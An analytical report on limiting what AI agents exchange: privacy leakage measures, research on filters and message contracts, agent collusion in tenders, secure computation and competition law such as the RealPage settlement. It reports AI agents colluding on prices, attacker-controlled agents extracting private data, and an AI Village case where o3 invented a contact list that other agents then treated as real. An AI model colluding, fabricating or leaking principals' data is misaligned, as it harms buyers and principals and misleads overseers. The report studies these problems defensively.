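All of these measurements require someone to decide first which disclosures are wrong. Most of the researchers rely on Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which treats a flow of information as proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor may not pass it on to the patient's bank.

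*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an information flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. B's agent may properly tell the buying agent about B's stock on the understanding that the city will use the answer only for this tender. It would be improper for the same figure to reach supplier A, or for the city to keep it for next year's price negotiations.

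*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) distinguishes secrecy, which keeps information from eavesdroppers, from privacy, which may also mean keeping it from the intended recipient. Encrypting the channel between B and the city would therefore not stop B's agent from telling the city too much.

Experiments support the emphasis on the recipient. Fu and Fu's program checks where a value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. Unauthorised disclosures increased most when they removed the check on the recipient.

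People disagree about norms, which weakens this approach. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which facts were appropriate to disclose, in the roles of three people who care about privacy to different degrees. Guo and colleagues protected a fact only if a model objected to its disclosure in all three such roles. Requiring unanimity makes the verdicts more credible but excludes the borderline cases, where an agent most needs guidance. A city and its suppliers can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the norms into the tender.

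### Measuring leakage in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose B's stock is equally likely to be any whole number of tonnes from 0 to 1,023, and the city needs 512 tonnes. There are 1,024 possibilities, or 2¹⁰, so the city would need 10 bits of information to learn the exact stock.

If B's agent states the exact figure, it reveals all 10 bits. If it answers only whether B has enough, 512 possibilities remain, or 9 bits of uncertainty, so the answer reveals 1 bit. The city can decide equally well in both cases.

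Mutual information generalises this subtraction. It is the average amount by which a message M reduces the recipient's uncertainty about a private fact S:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty in bits before the message, and H(S | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the message is unrelated to the fact, the mutual information is zero.

If the city later announces that B will deliver 512 tonnes from stock, everybody learns that B had enough. In that case, B's short answer leaked nothing beyond the task's output, while its exact stock figure would have leaked 9 bits.

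The limit on leakage has to cover the whole conversation. After learning that B has at least 512 tonnes, the buying agent could ask whether it has at least 768, and so on, halving the range each time. Each answer reveals only 1 bit, so a rule that allows 1 bit per message would permit them all, yet ten answers reveal the exact stock. If several recipients can compare messages, the limit has to cover all the messages they receive, taken together.

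Counting answers gives only a rough measure of how much an agent has leaked. The total leakage is the information in the first answer plus whatever each later answer adds to the earlier ones. Once the city knows that B has at least 512 tonnes, the answer to a question about 500 tonnes adds nothing. Refusals can also reveal the stock, so the rule for refusing should depend on what the agent has already revealed, not on the stock itself.

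Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when one possible answer reveals a lot. Suppose the city knows that B's depot holds no more than 520 tonnes, and every amount up to that is equally likely. The answer to the question about 512 tonnes now reveals only about 0.13 bits on average, because it is nearly always "no". But a "yes" leaves only nine possibilities and reveals almost 6 bits. The example also shows that leakage depends on what the recipient already knows, which the sender may be unable to find out.

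For real conversations, nobody knows the probabilities that the formula requires, so Xu and colleagues measure how often an attacker program guesses the private fact correctly with and without the internal messages. The attacker sees the final output both times, so the difference in accuracy is leakage beyond the output. This method can show only that a leak exists, since a better attacker might infer more.

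### Stating the design problem

The sender's task is to choose a rule for turning what it knows into a message. The best rule solves the following problem:

minimise I(S; M) subject to E[loss(a(M), Y)] ≤ ε

Y stands for the facts that determine which action is right, a(M) is the action the recipient takes after reading the message, and E is the average over all situations. The limit ε is the largest expected loss the principals will accept. In the salt tender, with no loss allowed, the solution is the 1-bit answer. It can't be smaller because the decision depends on that bit.

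Letting the city split its order is a small change to the decision, but it changes the result considerably. The city will now take whatever B has, up to 512 tonnes. To avoid any loss, B's agent must reveal its exact stock when it has less than 512 tonnes and say "512 or more" otherwise. This reveals 10 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, or 5.5 bits on average. If B rounds smaller amounts down to a multiple of 128 tonnes, the average falls to 2 bits. The city then misses about 32 tonnes of available salt on average, so this rule is acceptable only if ε is at least that large.

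In statistics, a summary of data is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the full data contain nothing more about it. For example, the number of heads in 100 coin tosses is sufficient for estimating whether the coin is biased, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A sufficient message between agents only has to preserve the decision, so a message that is minimal for one decision may be useless for a later one. "B has enough" is sufficient for awarding 512 tonnes, but not for estimating how much B could deliver in an emergency.

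*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) compares two well-known optimisation problems that describe the trade-off when a summary may lose some useful information. In the information bottleneck, the goal is to find the summary that contains the most information about a target while limiting the total information it contains about the original data. In the privacy funnel, the goal is to find the summary that reveals the least about a private fact while keeping a required amount of information about the data the sender wants to share.

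A limit on the length of agents' messages resembles the bottleneck because it restricts all information equally, whereas the funnel restricts only information about the private fact. B's agent could send the city a hundred pages of public road-salt standards without revealing anything about B, but the short message "923 tonnes" reveals 10 bits.

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) introduced the funnel. It justifies mutual information as a measure of privacy by proving that it limits how much any attacker can gain from a message, provided the attacker's loss from a wrong guess is bounded. Low mutual information therefore protects against attackers whose aims the sender doesn't know. Finding the best summary is hard even when all the probabilities are known. The paper's algorithm improves a summary step by step and may stop at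 one that is better than similar summaries but not the best overall.

### Working out what a task needs

An operator can apply the same reasoning without calculating probabilities. In the salt tender, it leads to five steps:

1. Name the decision. The buying agent must decide by Monday 18:00 whether to order 512 tonnes from B. "Assess supplier B" would be too vague, because almost any fact about B could bear on it.
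2. List what could change the decision. B's price, its uncommitted stock and its delivery time could each do so. The names of its other customers could not.
3. Find the coarsest answer that still settles each point. The city needs the exact price to compare bids, but only a yes or no on stock and on delivery by Wednesday 06:00.
4. Fix the recipient, the purpose and the expiry. The answers go to the buying agent, for this tender only, and expire once it has placed the order.
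5. Define how an agent may ask for more. The request should name the missing fact and the decision it could change, and someone other than the requesting agent should approve it.

Xu and colleagues automate the third and fourth steps in a system called Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC). The application's developer writes a list of possible messages, which may range from a full explanation to a bare receipt. The program discards those that are insufficient for the task or break the rules, then chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk. The choice is "minimum" only relative to this list, so the program won't find a coarser answer that nobody has written down.

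MNC then attaches a contract to the chosen message. The contract specifies the message's purpose, recipient, permitted fields and expiry, where it may go next, and whether an agent may store it. A separate program checks the contract every time an agent tries to send, forward, store or retrieve the message. Anything an agent derives from the message must carry the same limits or stricter ones.

Fu and Fu's program is a model for the fifth step. It examines each value that an agent is about to send to an outside service and either releases it, withholds it or asks the user. For example, a hotel may need the dates the user has just given, but the program asks before sending a phone number from the user's stored profile. It needed to ask about only about a fifth of the values.

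Asking a question first shortened the reply in Chu and Shen's service-manual task, but a question can also reveal information. If a city running a tender asks B "Do you have 512 tonnes?", B doesn't have to reveal its stock, but it learns what the city needs, which may affect its price. If neither side should learn the other's figure, a mediator (a trusted party or program that returns only an agreed result) could compare the two.

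### When nobody knows which fact will matter

The procedure is weakest at the second step, which assumes that someone can list the relevant facts in advance. Suppose B's agent knows that a bridge will close on Tuesday. B doesn't use the bridge, so the closure doesn't affect its answers about stock and delivery. The city is about to order salt for the northern district from A, whose lorries must cross the bridge, and neither A nor the city has heard of the closure. The city has no reason to ask B about it, and B doesn't know which route A will take. The fifth step doesn't help, because an agent can only request a fact that it knows is missing.

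The hidden-profile tests have the same structure, and most groups of agents did badly on them even with no limit on what they could share. A limit that permitted only answers to listed questions would probably make this worse. The closure is not private, so a limit on private information would let B's agent mention it, but a limit on length or topics might not. Operators can reduce the problem by letting agents volunteer public facts freely.

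Deciding what to share is harder when the unexpected fact is private. B may be about to close its northern depot, which the city would want to know before relying on B for emergencies later in the winter. B's agent could report that it has information relevant to future deliveries and let B decide whether to disclose more. Even this warning reveals something, and the agent must first recognise that the fact matters.

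Xu and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem on 400 cases in which the task required evidence derived from private facts, so a bare receipt was not always enough. Agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. With MNC, exposure fell to 4.2%, but success fell to 68.4% and the system gave up on 22.8% of cases. When a trusted broker could handle the difficult cases, success rose to 80.4%. The researchers had specified the necessary evidence beforehand, and success is likely to fall further where nobody can do so.

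### What restrictions cost in completed work

Li and colleagues tested ways to divide information among agents with different roles, as did Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*. The table lists their results with those for the other restrictions. Each row uses its own measure of leakage, so the table shows what each restriction changed but not which is best.

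| Restriction | Leakage, without → with | Work completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on internal messages (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Internal leakage: 31.5% → 2.4% | Tasks completed: 78.6% → 73.9% |
| MNC (Xu and colleagues) | Attacker's extra accuracy: 32.6 → 3.5 points | Tasks completed: 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Separate agents to extract, check and write (Li and colleagues) | Secrets leaked: 23.0% → 5.0% | Public facts omitted: 12.0% → 20.0% |
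| Filter by role, with OpenAI's o1 (Shi, Wan and colleagues) | Correct refusals: 15.9% → 97.6% | Correct answers: 95.1% → 96.6% |
| Release, ask or withhold (Fu and Fu) | Unauthorised values released: 84% → 9% | Tasks completed: 97% → 97% |

MNC appears to improve both privacy and performance. Xu and colleagues tested three small models, each on 200 scenarios in which agents with private information had to coordinate over several rounds. Part of the improvement probably came from simpler messages, since MNC used 23% fewer tokens than unrestricted sharing. A comparison system that could send only short receipts leaked no more than MNC and completed 52.8% of tasks, so the form of the message accounts for most of the gain. Stronger models may have less trouble with long messages and so gain less from shortening them.

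Limiting leakage over the whole conversation lowered task success by another 9 percentage points in the main comparison, to 47.3%, while the attacker's extra accuracy fell only from 3.5 to 2.6 points. In a separate test of different limits, the recommended setting lowered success by about 2 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The strictest limit reduced success to 42.1%, and the system gave up in about a quarter of runs.

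Xu and colleagues also tested the contracts separately by keeping the message text the same. When the system only edited the text, which can't stop anyone from forwarding a message, 99.9% of forbidden attempts to forward, log, store or later retrieve a message succeeded. With MNC, 0.4% succeeded. An ordinary monitor without MNC's method of choosing messages reduced the figure to 0.8%, so nearly all of this protection comes from having a program enforce the rules. The protection covers only the channels that pass through that program.

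Li and colleagues claim 18% less leakage on one benchmark, ConfAIde, and 19% less on another. In ConfAIde, several people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later. A model must then summarise the meeting for everyone, including the public information but not the secret. Li and colleagues divided this work between an agent that lists what happened, one that marks the private parts and one that writes the summary. With GPT-4o, secrets leaked in 5.0% of summaries instead of 23.0%, a drop of 18 percentage points, or 78% in relative terms.

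The same arrangement left out public information more often, and the share of summaries with either fault fell only from 26.3% to 24.5%. Another arrangement, in which the writing agent saw the marked list but not the transcript, did better overall. Its summaries leaked secrets in 8.5% of cases, omitted public facts in 10.0%, and had either fault in 17.5%. A single agent that reasoned step by step leaked only 2.0% of secrets but omitted public facts in 32.5% of cases. Comparing leakage alone would therefore favour the agent that withholds too much.

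On PrivacyLens, where agents write emails and take similar actions, Li and colleagues report that privacy improved by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Helpfulness fell only from 2.56 to 2.53 on a 0-to-3 scale. These scores cover the agents' final actions, but the arrangement also sends private details from one agent to another, which El Yagoubi and colleagues could count as internal leakage.

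Shi, Wan and colleagues built EPEAgents, a system that places a filtering agent between a user's profile and three agents with financial or medical roles. Each agent received only the parts of the profile that matched its role, and the system could ask the user for permission to release more. In tests with 25 invented profiles and six models, the restriction changed the share of correct answers by only −0.5 to +2.1 percentage points. But the privacy score measures only whether an agent declines to answer questions outside its role, not whether someone could infer the answers from other messages. The filter also has to be a capable model. When Gemini 1.5 did the filtering for agents running on o1, the privacy score fell from 97.6% to 58.7%.

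Fu and Fu's result depends on how users respond to requests. In their 120 tasks, a simulated user approves every request, and success falls to about 93% if the user refuses them all. Real users might misunderstand the requests or approve them without reading. Fu and Fu also tested a simpler method, an instruction to protect privacy, which reduced unauthorised disclosure on ordinary tasks to 7% or less for every model but lowered average task success to about 75%. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, such an instruction cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but in internal channels only from 31% to 29%, apparently because the agents did not treat a message to a colleague as a disclosure.

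Two other approaches make agents consider the recipient before sending anything. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) tests a system that judges each disclosure in the context of the whole task. Agents under an attacker's control obtained 0.99 inappropriate items on average, compared with 2.90 without protection and 1.58 when the system considered only the local conversation. A related version kept 84.4–98.8% of the unprotected agents' task performance, depending on the models. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) adds reasoning about what recipients could infer, which reduced privacy failures by 53–80%, with trade-offs that also varied by model. Most of the recorded leaks occurred in steps that the agent completed successfully, so an operator who checks only whether the work got done would miss them.

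## Ways to restrict exchange and what each one prevents

Each restriction on exchange reduces some harms but not others, and several reduce one harm while making another worse. For example, a filter that stops supplier B's agent from naming its customers does not stop it from offering supplier A the northern district, nor does it help if all three suppliers' agents rely on the same wrong forecast.

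### Fixed fields and permissions

The simplest restriction replaces free text with a form whose fields the operator defines, and a program rejects everything else. In the salt tender, a bid might contain a whole-number price from 1 to 200 per tonne, a yes or no for 512 tonnes, and another for delivery by Wednesday 06:00. That allows 200 × 2 × 2 = 800 different bids, so the contents of one bid can carry at most log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits, while a page of free text can carry thousands. The price accounts for 7.6 of the 9.6 bits, and the city needs the price anyway.

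A form therefore limits leakage and leaves little room to negotiate a division of districts. Reid and colleagues also rank forms among the most effective ways to stop errors from spreading, because fewer wrong outputs look acceptable to the next agent. But a form does not make the suppliers' forecasts more independent or prevent collusion through the prices themselves. Agents may also start using permitted values to mean something the operator did not intend.

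The main drawback is that B's agent cannot report a closed bridge if the form has no field for it. Agents can also still interpret the same field differently. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that, for agents of different organisations, the contract define the key terms and both agents restate a deal in a fixed format before committing to it. A cooling-off period then gives their principals time to cancel.

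Permission systems, such as Xu and colleagues' message contracts, control who may receive a value and for what purpose. Reid and colleagues describe two designs that also keep the agent away from the data. In one, the agent writes its message with placeholders, and a separate program checks the recipient's permissions before inserting the real values. In the other, a planning agent writes a script for processing the data, and an interpreter runs the script, tracks where each value came from and blocks any transfer to an unauthorised destination.

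An agent that never sees a number cannot leak it, but it also cannot reason about it. If B's agent sees only a placeholder for B's stock, it cannot lower its price in response to a full depot. Permissions can block messages between rivals, but they do not prevent tacit collusion or shared errors, and the sender cannot take data back once another organisation has it.

Programs also need to check permissions at the moment they send a message. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent authorized to spend up to $20,000. Its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit.

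### Keeping memories, answers and models apart

Operators can give an agent a separate memory for each task, principal or business partner, so that nothing it learns in one setting carries over to another. This stops an agent that serves two principals from mixing up their facts. It also stops an agent from treating something another agent made up as evidence.

Reid and colleagues describe such a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Separate storage would have kept the error from spreading. A label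 on the file recording who had created it and on what evidence might have done the same while letting the agents keep sharing files.

Separate memories can also hinder collusion, since Cahyono's agents stopped colluding once both memories were gone. But the agents also lose useful experience. A buying agent that starts afresh each winter forgets that B delivered late last year. Without its memory, B's agent could not notice that a rival was working out B's stock through a series of small questions, so a separate program would have to keep a running total of what B has revealed.

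Asking agents to answer before any discussion prevents them from copying one another. The operator gives each agent the same question and compares their answers. Keeping the original answers on record matters as much as collecting them separately, because dissent tends to disappear during discussion. For the discussion, Reid and colleagues suggest varying who speaks first, assigning one agent to disagree, and summarising the exchange so that a repeated majority answer does not dominate it.

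Sealed bids make collusion harder by hiding bidders' offers from one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions are especially vulnerable to collusion because bidders can signal their intentions and punish a rival immediately. In a sealed tender, a cartel member can undercut the others and win before they can respond.

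Agents that answer independently still share any error that comes from their models' common origin. Using different models reduces this overlap only partly, and it can lower accuracy if the additional models are weaker. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is then right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best agent alone. Different models are therefore more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for outvoting the strongest model. Using them does not reduce leakage, and the evidence on whether it hinders collusion is mixed.

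### Mediators and joint computation

How well a mediator protects private information depends on the result it returns. Suppose the city would pay at most 60 per tonne for an extra load, and B would accept no less than 50. Both tell a mediator their limits, and it confirms that a deal is possible. If the mediator always splits the difference, it announces 55, and each side can calculate the other's limit from its own. If it instead tests a price fixed in advance, such as 57, each side learns only whether the other accepts 57. This protects the limits better but loses some deals. If the city's limit were 56, for example, the trade would fail although both sides could gain from it.

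Robert Aumann showed in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974) that a mediator can also help players coordinate. It privately recommends an action to each player, who follows the recommendation because they expect the others to follow theirs. A road department could use such a mediator to assign lorries to districts without showing every contractor the whole plan. The suppliers could also use one to decide who bids in which district, so even perfect privacy does not prevent a cartel. A mediator can also pass one error to everybody, for example by basing all its recommendations on the same bad forecast.

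A mediator has to see everyone's information, so the participants must trust it. Secure multiparty computation is a family of protocols that removes this requirement by letting participants calculate a result together while learning nothing beyond what their own inputs and the result imply. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) with the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth.

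Suppose the city wants to know how much uncommitted salt its three suppliers have in total. A has 450 tonnes, B 300 and C 270. A splits its figure into three numbers that look random, such as 6,200, 1,750 and 2,500. They add up to 10,450, but only the last four digits count, which gives 450. A keeps one number and sends one each to B and C, who split and share their own figures in the same way. Each supplier adds up the three numbers it now holds and reports the sum. Adding the three sums and again keeping only the last four digits gives the total, 1,020 tonnes.

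No supplier has seen another's stock during the calculation. But if the city announces the total, A can subtract its own 450 tonnes and learn that B and C have 570 between them. If C then tells A its figure, A can work out B's exactly. The protocol protects the inputs only during the calculation, so the operator still has to choose a result that does not reveal them.

Peter Bogetoft and colleagues described an early commercial use in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009). About 1,200 Danish farmers used such a protocol in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. They did not want their bids to show Denmark's only sugar processor how profitable their farms were. The processor, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one of three computers, and no computer could read the bids by itself. The calculation took about half an hour.

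The participants must agree in advance on exactly what to calculate, so the method suits a recurring auction better than an open-ended conversation. The method also does not check whether the inputs are true. To check them, Reid and colleagues suggest certificates that confirm a claim without revealing the details behind it. For example, an auditor could certify that B has at least 512 tonnes, so the city would not need to see B's stock records.

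### Noise, delay and aggregation

Operators can also let information through but make it less precise. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), adds random noise to a published figure and guarantees how little that figure can reveal about any one contributor. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one supplier's data. For every set S of possible published results, the method must satisfy:

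P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the loss limit in the message problem. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including B's true data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The usual way to protect a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one supplier can change the total.

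If each supplier can change the total by up to 1,000 tonnes and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,414 tonnes, which is more than the three suppliers' combined stock of 1,020 tonnes. For 300 suppliers with 150,000 tonnes between them, the same noise would be about 1% of the total. Differential privacy therefore works well for large groups and badly for the small ones in which collusion is easiest. Publishing repeated totals also weakens the protection. Under the simplest accounting, 52 weekly figures at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52 for the year, and keeping the yearly ε at 1 would require 52 times as much noise in each figure.

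Adding noise to the figures agents receive makes secret undercutting harder to detect, which hinders collusion. But if every agent relies on the same noisy figure, they all share its error. Giving each agent a figure with different noise avoids this, though agents that compare their figures can average much of the noise away.

Delaying data also slows the detection of undercutting. Under the condition derived earlier for the monthly tender, a delay of seven months breaks a cartel whose members have a discount factor of 0.95, but a delay of three months does not. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the cartel takes a delay of 34 months. These figures assume that the suppliers have no other way of noticing undercutting.

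Aggregation hides the individual firm inside a total or average. It fails in small groups because A could subtract its own stock from the announced total to learn how much the others hold. Delay and aggregation also make data less useful for honest purposes, since the city cannot use last year's average stock to find out who can deliver on Wednesday.

### What competition law allows firms to exchange

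Competition authorities have weighed the benefits of shared data against its dangers for much longer than AI agents have existed. In the European Union, the main guidance is the European Commission's 2023 *Horizontal Guidelines*, which explain how the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to competitors. Some exchanges, such as telling rivals about future prices, are so likely to restrict competition that the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. For others it examines the likely effects, and several features of the information matter:

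- Age. Recent data help firms to coordinate and to notice deviations, while genuinely historic data rarely do. The guidelines set no fixed limit, but data several times older than the usual contract or pricing cycle in the industry can count as historic.
- Aggregation. Totals are safer than individual figures, provided that enough firms contribute.
- Identifiability. Removing names is not enough if the recipients can work out whose data they are seeing.
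- Public availability. Data are genuinely public only if all competitors and customers can obtain them equally easily. Figures that a customer could find only by visiting every supplier don't qualify merely because no one keeps them secret.
- Frequency. Frequent exchanges make deviations easier to detect, although a single exchange can be unlawful if it concerns, say, next month's prices.

The same exchange is also more dangerous among a few similar firms in a stable market than among many different ones. In *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), the European Commission prohibited a few large manufacturers from sharing detailed sales figures for individual firms and small areas, even though they shared no prices. It did so because the figures let each firm see at once when a rival was gaining customers. The Commission did not object to sharing individual firms' figures that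 were more than a year old.

Receiving information can also be enough, because under the guidelines a firm that accepts a rival's plans without objecting is presumed to take them into account, unless it makes clear that it does not want them or reports them to the authorities. A supplier's agent would therefore need a rule for unwanted messages from rivals as well as for the messages it sends. The guidelines also cover exchange through a third party, such as a shared pricing tool. For legitimate data pools, they recommend that each participant see only its own data and the final aggregated results, and that an independent manager bound by confidentiality run the pool.

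Restrictions can also depend on what the data is about. In 2014, American authorities issued a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it reassured firms about exchanging technical details such as signs of an attack, as opposed to prices, output, customers or costs. A similar rule would let the salt suppliers warn one another about a closed bridge.

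### The American safety zones and RealPage

American authorities once offered more certainty. In their 1996 *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*, they said they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each statistic also had to include data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and recipients had to be unable to identify any provider's prices. The rules applied to health care, but firms in other industries came to rely on them too.

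The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that algorithms had undermined the assumptions behind the safety zones. Software can make useful predictions from data that was once too old or too general to matter, and a third party that runs software for all the competitors can help them coordinate.

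RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, became the leading example. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected confidential data on new leases, renewal offers and occupancy from competing landlords, and its software used the data to recommend prices to all of them. The department alleged that this arrangement, together with built-in rules that tended to push rents up, aligned the landlords' prices. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organised.

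RealPage was in effect a mediator. A landlord could receive a recommendation without seeing any rival's leases, so a measure of leakage between landlords might have found little. The alleged harm came from how the software used the data to set competing landlords' prices.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), under which RealPage settled without admitting liability, treats running the software differently from training the models behind it. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only public data and the owner's own confidential data, with narrow exceptions. RealPage also may not show landlords their rivals' confidential data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", except for some results of older surveys.

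The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train models on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may use competitors' rent data only to train a model that predicts whether tenants will renew. Its existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and any future models trained on such data must not distinguish areas within the country. These limits let a model learn how tenants generally respond to rent increases without learning what a nearby building charges.

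The Justice Department chose 12 months because that is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer. Under the European test of several contract lengths, 12-month-old lease data might still count as recent. But the settlement also restricts what the data may be used for. The department notes that the right limits depend on the industry.

Other terms protect landlords' freedom to decide for themselves. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it hard to reject them, and any automatic acceptance must use limits the landlord has set. Limits on daily price changes must allow decreases as large as increases. The company must also stop collecting confidential data through market surveys. A monitor oversees compliance for three years.

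The settlement still lets competing landlords use the same software, so the rents it recommends to them may still move together. To limit this, the settlement forbids RealPage from giving competitors in the same area the same artificial demand curve or the same borrowed data when a building's own history is too short. No one knows yet whether these rules will lower rents.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). A court also allowed a group of states to pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a November review by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

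American law had no general safe harbour for information exchange in late 2026. In December 2024, the authorities had also withdrawn broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which included a safety zone for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, with algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the possible topics, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. No replacement seems to have appeared by November. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that eleven states and the District of Columbia urged the authorities to judge each case on its facts.

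In a case about frozen potatoes, four producers allegedly sent weekly sales data to a shared analytics platform. The Justice Department clarified its position on such exchanges in a February 2026 filing, which Mondaq's *DOJ Clarifies Stance On Information-sharing Practices With Statement Of Interest* summarises. The department said that exchanges are not presumed lawful even if the data are aggregated, anonymous and backward-looking, and that it makes no difference whether firms exchange the data directly or through an intermediary.

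Courts have focused on whether firms pool confidential data. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim against Atlantic City hotels. According to Morrison Foerster, the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave current confidential data to a common pricing platform, knew their competitors did the same and usually followed its recommendations. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds the law clear for tools that pool competitors' confidential data and for tools that use each client's data separately, but uncertain for tools that mix a firm's own data with data from the wider market. It also reports that British authorities opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains that allegedly shared information through a data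 provider.

These cases concern software that people chose and configured. They offer less guidance on agents that learn on their own to keep prices high, because American law generally requires proof of an agreement.

### Adapting anti-cartel measures to agents

Idowu and colleagues divide defences against cartels into five groups: penalties, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose a counterpart of each for AI agents. Restrictions on exchange belong mainly to market design, which is meant to make collusion difficult from the start.

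Recommended restrictions include limiting messages to information relevant to the task and giving agents only delayed or aggregated reports of one another's actions. Agents could also see different parts of the situation, so that none can tell whether a partner has broken an agreement or is acting on different information. Changing the names agents use with one another, moving agents between groups and adding new agents would break up lasting partnerships.

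The human precedents are encouraging. Container shipping companies used to announce price increases that they were not bound to make, and the European Commission thought these announcements served as signals between competitors. It got the companies to stop without fining them. In France, three mobile phone operators avoided low-cost offers until a fourth entered the market in 2012, after which all three launched cheap brands.

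There is much less evidence for agents. In the most direct test that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated pricing programs that learn by trial and error and penalised them for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. However, a group that already charges one high price would escape the penalty if the average is calculated from the group's own prices. On market design, Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues' finding that larger and more diverse groups colluded less. They also describe a scheme that guarantees revenue to the first program to leave a cartel, but it has only theoretical support. They cite no comparable tests of changing names or of giving agents different views of the situation, so those proposals rest on analogy and theory.

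Reid and colleagues discuss who can impose such measures when agents belong to different organisations. A firm can restrict its own agent's messages and memory. A contract between the firms can define terms, require tests and oblige everyone to apply the same controls. The shared platform can enforce message formats, confine agents to approved channels and monitor all of them for suspicious patterns. The contract and the platform matter most for preventing collusion, because collusion usually benefits the firm that runs the colluding agent, which gives that firm little reason to restrict it voluntarily.

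### When restrictions work against each other

Encryption and secure computation hide private information from outsiders, including those looking for collusion. Three suppliers could run a protocol that assigns each of them a district to bid for, and no participant would hold a record of the whole arrangement. An operator that wants both privacy and supervision could allow secure computation only for approved calculations, such as the total stock, and block other encrypted channels between rivals. It could also monitor the bids, which remain visible to the buyer.

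Reid and colleagues want organisations to share their agents' records with the platform to detect patterns that no single firm can see. This monitoring would pool current, confidential information from competitors, as happened with RealPage. The platform would have to follow the European rule for data pools and show each firm only its own records and aggregated results. It should also have no role in setting prices.

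Changing agents' names makes it harder for them to sustain collusion because they cannot recognise each other, but it also means that a buyer cannot avoid a supplier with a record of broken promises and nobody can trace a harmful action to the agent responsible. For this reason, Reid and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent identity linked to its principal. A platform can limit collusion and still hold agents accountable if it knows their real identities and shows competitors only temporary ones. In a market with three suppliers, though, the suppliers would probably recognise one another by their bids.

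When agents answer independently, misunderstandings can take longer to correct. If the suppliers' agents work separately until the city compares their bids at 18:00, the city may discover only then that they used different deadlines. The solution is to let agents ask the operator what the task means at any time before they commit. The operator sends its reply to all of them, but they still don't see one another's answers.

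### The restrictions compared

The table shows the typical effect of each restriction when an operator uses it alone.

| Restriction | Collusion | Correlated error | Leakage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Hinders explicit collusion, not tacit | Slows the spread of errors | Reduces it | No room for unexpected facts |
| Permission by recipient and purpose | Can block messages between rivals | Little effect | Reduces it until a permitted recipient misuses the data | Someone must write and update the rules |
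| Separate memories | Weakens collusion that depends on history | Contains inventions | Stops mixing between principals | Lost experience, repeated work |
| Independent answers first | Hinders coordination while answers are sealed | Prevents copying, not errors of shared origin | Little effect | Slower repair of misunderstandings |
| Mediator | Can prevent it or organise it | Can pass one error to everyone | Reduces it between participants | Everyone must trust the mediator |
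| Secure multiparty computation | As with a mediator, but harder to detect | As with a mediator | Protects inputs, but the result may reveal them | Calculation fixed in advance, inputs unchecked |
| Added noise | Makes undercutting harder to detect | One noisy figure misleads everyone alike | Reduces it by a provable amount | Inaccurate for small groups |
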